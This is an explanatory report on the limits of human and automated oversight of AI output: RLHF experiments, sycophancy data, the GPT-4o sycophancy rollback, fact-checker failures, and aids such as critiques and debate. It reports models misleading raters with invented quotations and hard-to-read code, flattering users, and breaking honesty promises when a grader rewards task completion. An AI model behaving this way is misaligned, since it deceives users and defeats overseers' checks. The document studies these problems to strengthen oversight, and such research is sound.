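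Training on choices by raters who see only part of a model's work can produce a model that looks better than the best possible model but is actually worse. The paper proves that whenever this happens, raters must overestimate the trained model's work more than the best model's, underestimate it less, or both. This is because the gap between how good the work looks and how good it is equals the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate, and the gap is larger for the trained model. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, raters who choose by the Bradley-Terry formula according to what they believe happened, and logs that always look the same when the same things happen.

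A rater who doesn't open an answer's sources also sees only part of the evidence. This problem is easier to fix because the rater could open them, but if they don't, the label is the same as if the sources were unavailable.

### An experiment with timed raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. Raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF one at a time, without being told which version had produced them.

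In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters were native English speakers recruited through the freelance platform Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, earning $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The reference labels came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit.

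In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments for this kind of question and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of how raters checked programs, since raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Still, the programming result concerns training on a weak check rather than on raters' actual choices.

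| Training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after the models were trained, although the models were barely more accurate, if at all. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 in programming. When the models were trained on verdicts about arguments, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

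Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise didn't happen simply because the trained model had solved the questions with the most obvious errors. Raters didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the version of the experiment, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on correctness, its accuracy improved and its errors misled raters far less often.

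The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. For example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations containing economic statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests raters tried. In one case, its program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a rater wrote.

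### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found problems that the original 2024 paper hadn't mentioned. In the reading task, the reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

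The model in training also usually lacked the information it needed. The code cut each story to a fraction of its length, and GPT-4o judged that the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

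They then repeated the training with Arena-based rewards, giving both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

The missing stories can't explain the whole difference. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the original training, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The fall therefore also depended on the older model or its prompt, which contradicts their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible.

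Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters can't check everything either. This is a fair defence of the reward model. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so a rater with three minutes is also judging partly by how the argument sounds. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, which a developer who wanted correct answers would avoid. The team also pointed to an earlier study whose human judges hadn't seen the full story, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other information.

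Only one of the three versions of the experiment has been repeated this way. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the model for the programming task, but they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

They also didn't repeat the human study, so the original measurements of raters still stand. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, which shows that a model can learn to mislead raters when it is rewarded for persuading them and has no way to be right. The experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF does this. The 72% result suggests that a model can become much more accurate under a reward model based on people's votes, if both the model and the reward model have the evidence. But nobody has tested whether raters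 can spot the errors in the other 28% of its answers. Those errors could be harder to catch even though there are fewer of them, as the example of the 1,000 answers shows.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. Raters might reward it because they enjoy agreement or because they don't realise the belief is false.

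*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found signs in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF that training on raters' choices teaches models to exploit the raters' mistakes. Crowdworkers were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, other things being equal, but they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

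Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers about 266 common misconceptions. In each pair, a sycophantic answer agreed with the misconception and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. To make the sycophantic answer as persuasive as possible, the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because they didn't hold the false beliefs, the experiment tested whether a persuasive argument could mislead them, not whether they favoured answers that agreed with them.

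The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human choices, made similar errors. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above the full correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a brief, unexplained correction 95% of the time, perhaps because it gave detailed answers higher scores. Yet using this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers reduced some forms of sycophancy. Other forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand, so raters' choices can't be the only cause.

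A study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the preference for answers that agree with the user is fairly weak and depends on who is choosing. The study used a language model to grade how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The last two columns below give the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more than the other answer, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

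| Dataset | Who chose | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the prompt | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users who had written the prompt | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters in five countries | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because agreeing with a true claim is correct. Worryingly, Arena's users favoured agreement most strongly (+23.4) when they had made a moral or personal claim that deserved a challenge, while the crowdworkers showed only a slight preference in such cases. People may find it harder to reject an answer that defends their own conduct than one that defends a stranger's. The datasets also contain different prompts and models, so the contrast may have other causes.

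Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, partly because the two answers often agreed with the user to the same degree. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. A 59% win rate is a small preference in any single choice, but intensive training could amplify it, as in the earlier table. Without enough examples of false claims in the data, the reward model might also learn that agreement is good in general.

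### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

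The update included several changes, among them a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish tests that isolated the effect of the ratings.

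OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the new model against the old one with a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs-up ratings, choices between side-by-side answers and how much people use the model, and the results suggested that users liked the update.

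Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable user data and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

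OpenAI had relied partly on the same kind of feedback to train the model and then to approve it. If users reward flattery during training, asking more users which model they prefer is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The expert testers, who judged the model against OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, came closer to spotting the problem.

This case is evidence about user feedback, which differs from paid raters' labels. A user who clicks thumbs-up is often reacting to praise for their own idea and has no guidelines to follow, while a paid rater usually judges an answer to somebody else and may have instructions to put correctness before tone. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has led production models to mislead people, but they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how often training on paid raters' labels does the same. Paid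 raters' distance from the conversation protects against flattery more than against factual errors, most of which they still miss in long answers.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

In the cases described so far, a model could learn to exploit raters' mistakes because training reinforced answers that happened to score well. A model might also learn to work out what its grader wants and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents claiming the reverse.

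Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the model had learned about the grader affected its behavior much more later in training.

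The grader in those documents was an automated scorer, and the experiment doesn't show whether models come to track human raters in the same way. If they do, a model could act on what it had read about raters' weaknesses without having to discover them by trial and error.

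## Which errors do automated checks miss?

Automated checks work best on a single statement that a document the program can access clearly confirms or contradicts. They are weaker when true statements combine to give a false impression, or when the evidence is in a source the program doesn't search. In the medical study, GPT-5 found far more errors than a typical rater but still missed 20% to 29% of the errors that adjudicators confirmed.

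### How an automated fact-check works

In an invented example, a user asks whether a town's new water filters are safe, and a chatbot replies: "The town fitted new water filters this year. Forty residents caught stomach infections. The council held an emergency meeting."

All three sentences are true, but the infections came first, in January. The council met in February and fitted the filters in March, and the infections stopped. The answer makes the cure look like the cause, yet it passes every step of a typical fact-check:

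1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, in this case three. This discards the order of the sentences, which is what makes the answer misleading.
2. The program searches for each claim. It finds the council's minutes and a health report, but none of the claims gives it a reason to look up when the infections began or ended.
3. The model compares each claim with the search results. The health report dates the infections to January, but the claim gives no date, so the two don't conflict.
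4. The program combines the verdicts, often as the share of claims that the evidence supports. Here that is 3 out of 3, or 100%.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no rule in the literature guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Splitting can improve accuracy, but it also introduces mistakes.

### From SAFE to current checkers

The best-known early program of this kind is SAFE, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. It searches Google five times for each claim and reads only the snippets on the results page, not the web pages themselves. According to The Decoder, the researchers found that its verdicts on 16,011 facts matched human ratings from an earlier dataset 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases and the human raters in 19.

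The paper called this kind of performance "superhuman". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes an objection from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who suggested that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The sample also can't show how often SAFE and the raters were wrong together. If all their shared verdicts were right, SAFE's overall accuracy would be

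0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76 = 0.93

and the raters' would be 0.77. Any shared mistakes would lower both figures.

SAFE does much worse on harder material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on 621 sentences from long AI-written research reports. Their own program, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, retrieves documents and asks follow-up questions about details. The last column below is estimated from the published precision and recall.

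| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences approved | Unsupported sentences wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (with GPT-4.1) | 56% | 41% | About 20% |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 69% | 99% | About 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83% | 88% | About 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87% | 92% | About 20% |

About 60% of the sentences were supported, so a program that approved every sentence would have been more accurate than SAFE. SAFE mainly erred by rejecting supported sentences when its snippets didn't confirm them. DeepFact-Eval was more accurate because it avoided most of these false alarms, but it let through about as many unsupported sentences as SAFE did.

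People working alone also struggled with these reports. Specialists with PhD-level training judged sentences in their own fields. These included 143 hidden test sentences, 120 of them with planted errors. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test sentences correctly, so they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. A fairly simple AI checker got about 73% of the same sentences right. When the specialists reviewed the verdicts and evidence of successive checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

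### Real sources that don't support the claim

A program can easily confirm that a cited paper exists, but it has to read the paper to check whether it supports the claim. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a checker that opens each source, including PDFs, and compares the claim with the most relevant passages. They used it on answers in which models had to cite their sources.

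On research questions with web search on, only 6% to 7% of claims had a faulty reference. But the source did not support 52% of the claims from GPT-5.2 and 30% of those from Claude Opus 4.5. A program that checked only the references would have missed 88% of GPT-5.2's faulty claims and 76% of Opus 4.5's.

In one example, the citation was to the correct paper on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but the claim described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

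Two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking about 120 claims, or roughly five minutes per claim, which is more than many paid raters get for a whole task. They agreed 93% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Fan and colleagues' checker matched their joint verdicts 88% of the time, and SAFE did so 82% of the time, a difference of only about seven claims. Fan and colleagues' checker covers only claims that come with a reference, so it misses false sentences that lack one.

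### Omissions and misleading order

Fact-checking programs typically assume that whether a claim is true depends only on what it states, as Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, point out. Their add-on, TRACER, infers what a claim is meant to suggest, looks for relevant evidence that the claim leaves out, and estimates how much that evidence matters. Tang and colleagues report that it raised existing checkers' F1 scores on half-true claims by up to 16 points. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

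F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a method that tries to write out a fact that a text omits by comparing the text with other sources, which can work only if one of those sources contains the fact. In *RCMN* (2026), models given only a claim and its context often correctly predicted how readers would interpret a misleading message. They were much less reliable at identifying what made it misleading, particularly when the cause was an omission.

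Automated checks can be very dependable when a claim depends on arithmetic. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a program that uses a logic solver to check financial claims against company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. But a company's profit figure can be right and still mislead if the answer leaves out that most of the profit came from selling a building.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, studied true statements presented in a misleading order. GPT-4o-mini broke 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events. The researchers shuffled the events in each summary, and the model retold them as a smooth story in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, her evening with John seems to provoke the violence.

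The resulting benchmark, MontageLie, measures how often a checker with access to the original text scores a correct summary above a shuffled one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Checker (all using GPT-4o-mini) | Score |
|---|---|
| FactScore, which checks each claim separately | 50.5% |
| The model reading the whole summary | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, which also checks the order of events | 65.3% |

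DoveScore multiplies the share of events that are true by an order score:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs)

The water filter answer wrongly puts the filters before both the infections and the meeting, so two of the three pairs are in the wrong order. DoveScore would give the answer 33% instead of 100% if it worked out the true order correctly, but its score of 65.3% suggests that it often failed to do so.

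GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model that reads the whole text would probably do better. But a stronger model wouldn't help a checker that judges every claim separately, because each claim in a shuffled story is true.

### Evidence that the program doesn't see

Search results can leave out the evidence or distort it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how SAFE rejected the true claim that Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays. Gasalla's Wikipedia page supports the claim in several paragraphs, but the search snippets didn't show them. In another case, repetitive snippets led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

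If a fact isn't online, as with much local knowledge, a checker can only reject the claim, leave it undecided or rely on the model's memory. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that all the models tested did badly from memory, without outside information. Built-in web search helped, but not consistently.

The evidence needed to check a claim can also be in an earlier part of the conversation or the answer. Fan and colleagues checked computer code as a whole because a search for a single function could wrongly return "not found" when the code itself had defined it. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers carried over into later answers in the conversation.

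Automated checks may miss errors that experts recognize from records the program never receives. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of clinical nutrition answers in Indonesian, three experts reviewed 50 items and noted unsupported additions that the model judge had not flagged. The experts had seen the patient's diagnosis and body measurements, while the judge had only the answer and a reference answer. Part of the gap therefore came from missing information, and giving the judge the patient's record might remove that part. The experts also noted breaches of their profession's rules for nutrition diagnoses, which the judge's error categories didn't cover.

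### Natural errors are harder to find than planted ones

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on errors a model made on request and errors models made unprompted. Some of the unprompted errors came from their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, which has 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

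| Test material | Detector trained on labelled examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made on request (HaluEval) | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| Natural errors (TRIVIA+) | 0.663 | 0.694 |
| TRIVIA+, documents under 1,000 characters | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| TRIVIA+, documents over 5,000 characters | 0.504 | 0.621 |

Across all of TRIVIA+, the judge caught 82% of the wrong answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

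The reference labels came from 18 trained raters who compared each sentence of an answer with the document. After training, one rater's label was right about 77% of the time, and a label that two raters agreed on was right 89% of the time. For about a third of the data, two raters judged each item, and the researchers brought in as many as four more if those two disagreed. The researchers then removed the weakest raters and collected three judgements for each remaining item. An answer counted as wrong if any of its sentences was labelled wrong. Long documents are hard for people too, so mistakes in the labels may explain some of the drop in the last row.

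In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) tested six open models on 800 answers from real conversations from 2023, 251 of which contained a hallucination. The best model, Qwen3-32B, caught 65% of those 251, and 63% of the answers it flagged did contain a hallucination. Majority votes among several models did no better, which suggests the models tended to make the same mistakes.

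Five of the six models had lower F1 scores when they were also shown the previous question and answer. But only nine of the 251 hallucinations contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so the extra text could rarely help. The labels are also uncertain. Three people labelled the first 200 conversations, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.59, and one of them labelled the other 200 alone.

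A newer model can catch most false claims if it also flags many true ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's judgments with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At one setting, the model caught 92% of the false or mostly false claims but cleared only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. If 10 of every 100 claims were false, a checker with those rates would flag about 9 false claims and 43 true ones, so about 18% of its flags would be correct.

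### When a good checker seems to raise false alarms

These scores all depend on reference labels, and Cecil and Freedman's study showed that a good checker can look unreliable when the labels miss errors.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and raters find 20 of them without flagging any true claims. A checker flags 80 of the false claims and 10 true ones, so its real precision is 80 out of 90, or 89%. If it is equally likely to catch the errors that raters found and those they missed, 16 of its flags match the labels. Its measured precision is

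16 / 90 = 0.18

which is its real precision multiplied by the raters' recall (0.89 × 0.20). Its measured recall is still 80%, so it looks like a sensitive checker that constantly raises false alarms. A second checker that finds only the 20 errors the raters found would score 100% on both measures. A developer who trusted these labels would pick the second checker, which misses four times as many errors.

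Labels from a language model can make a checker look more accurate than it is. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human test labels with labels from a model judge, the F1 score of a similar judge rose from 0.69 to 0.93. The new labels were only 75% accurate, but the two judges made many of the same mistakes.

One remedy is to re-examine the cases where the checker and the label disagree. Huang and colleagues did this with two older benchmarks, and DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. The older labels clearly contained many errors, but this method can only raise a checker's score, because nobody re-examines the cases where the two agree. If 5% of the verdicts they agreed on in the second benchmark were wrong, the true accuracy would be about 89% instead of 93%.

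DeepFact's labels have a related weakness, because specialists revised them after reviewing evidence from earlier checkers, including versions of DeepFact-Eval. This may have given DeepFact-Eval an advantage in the comparison with SAFE. Planted errors would avoid much of this problem, but the HaluEval results show that they can be much easier to detect. A fairer test would use natural errors and have people re-examine the disagreements between the checker and the labels, along with a random sample of the verdicts on which they agree.

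## What makes raters more accurate?

Experiments suggest that raters judge facts more accurately when they have relevant evidence, and practice probably helps too. Seeing an AI assistant's verdict helps them when the verdict is right, but wrong verdicts mislead them, and neither warnings nor bonus pay has solved that problem. Developers can also improve the final labels by adjudicating flags from several sources, hiring experts or giving reliable raters more weight, but those measures don't make individual raters more accurate.

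### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

The most detailed study is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Crowdworkers from Prolific saw a whole answer and checked one sentence in it, and they could search the web. The reference label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

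The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences. It gave a verdict along with its search results, selected quotations and reasoning. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs with that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 valid runs, the confidence was 61%.

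They then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and used the raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences.

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% | not given for this round |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with raters judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
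| The same, with raters also shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

An appendix puts the raters' majority vote at 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but the AI was more accurate by either figure. The combination works because people did better than the AI on the uncertain sentences. Since these made up only 14.6% of the total, the overall gain was small:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

Even with evidence, the combined system got about 168 sentences wrong. By the same arithmetic, no rater reviewed about 125 of those, because the AI was confident about them. The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

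### Why evidence helped more than a verdict

To find out what kind of help works best, the researchers showed groups of about 70 raters different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
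| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row. The rise from 61.5% to 64.0% is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that evidence alone misled raters.

A likely reason is that the AI can find a useful quotation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who see only the quotation have to reach their own conclusion, but those who also see a verdict and a fluent explanation can just accept them, so they are more likely to over-rely on the AI. A verdict with a confidence score but no explanation had the same effect. The verdict alone did no statistically significant harm.

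Raters over-relied on the AI even though the instructions warned them several times that it could be wrong. Some raters could also earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct, but this did not reduce over-reliance.

An older experiment found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to verify, and half were true. Some participants received ten Wikipedia passages, and others received a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT.

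| What people saw | Overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |

Compared with the passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when they were right and lowered it by 19 when they were wrong. They therefore gave better results on average only if they were right more than 70% of the time:

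19 / (19 + 8) = 0.70

By the same calculation, adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence in the DeepMind study helps only when the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right 60.5% of the time on the uncertain sentences, which explains why evidence alone did better there.

A much more accurate assistant would pass this threshold, but the rater might then be unnecessary. If an assistant were right 95% of the time and people reacted to it as they did to ChatGPT, their accuracy would be about 84%, while a developer who accepted all the assistant's verdicts would get 95%.

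Si and colleagues also found that people given both the passages and the explanation were no more accurate than people given the passages alone. Another group saw one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. This reduced over-reliance but didn't clearly improve on the passages alone. One problem is that a model asked to defend a false position may produce nonsense. When asked to argue against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT said that it has 14, which supports the claim.

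### Practised raters needed less help

By the last round of the DeepMind study, the same pool of raters had become more practised. Without help, individuals judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

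This round also suggests that practice, rather than evidence, may explain much of the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The 89.3% without evidence came from the first round, while the researchers had opened the experiment with evidence to people from previous rounds. When they compared practised raters, the combined system scored 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it.

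The study can't show that practice caused the 7.6-point improvement, because practice wasn't randomly assigned and weaker raters may have dropped out. But the improvement was larger than the gain from any form of assistance on the uncertain sentences, which suggests that developers should retest an assistant as their raters gain experience.

All these scores measure agreement with other people's judgement. The researchers reviewed some of the reference labels and found them very accurate, but if 3% were wrong, a perfect rater would score only 97%. The AI had learned from demonstrations by another group of trained raters, and if those raters shared habits or blind spots with the people who supplied the labels, the comparison would favour the AI.

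### AI-written critiques

A critique points out possible faults, and the rater decides whether they are real. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of annotated errors, describes earlier work in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to review computer code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs in some of the code and described each one, so that later raters could tell whether a review had found it. Other contractors then reviewed the code, with or without CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent 50 minutes on each review.

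CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did alone. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those without help. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. These contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered out false alarms.

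The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and a persuasive critique could have misled some raters.

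Critiques can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original review scores were 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only weak evidence that the critique anchored their judgement, because it comes from four people and one paper.

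Another proposal is to have people critique an AI's critiques instead of its answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. A small model answered 46% correctly, and its critiques were right about 48% of the time. People were right 53% of the time when they critiqued the model's answers and slightly more often, 56%, when they critiqued its critiques.

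### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Supporters of this method hope a false argument will be easier to spot when an opponent can attack it. A 2022 experiment on reading comprehension found no benefit from a single round of written arguments, but two newer studies had better results. Both compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

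| Study | What people judged | Before and after a debate | Before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | Whether claims about COVID-19 were true | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants could question the models over three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes. Experts provided the reference labels after checking the claims against scientific papers.

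The comparison favours debate because the researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time, and an assistant that was usually right would do less harm. People switched to the correct answer in 75% of the cases where the adviser rightly disagreed with them, but they also abandoned a correct answer in 51% of the cases where it wrongly disagreed.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 human judgements across several experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. They chose topics that few people know about and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This helps explain why accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing before the debate and still only 7.6 points above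 it afterwards. Weighted voting among several people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate did not reliably help when models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

A more realistic test gives people an assistant that they know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four two-option questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant's answer was right for three of the four. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to it, but would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer.

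Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both options. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second experiment, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People who already expect an answer to be right may search for evidence that supports it instead of testing it.

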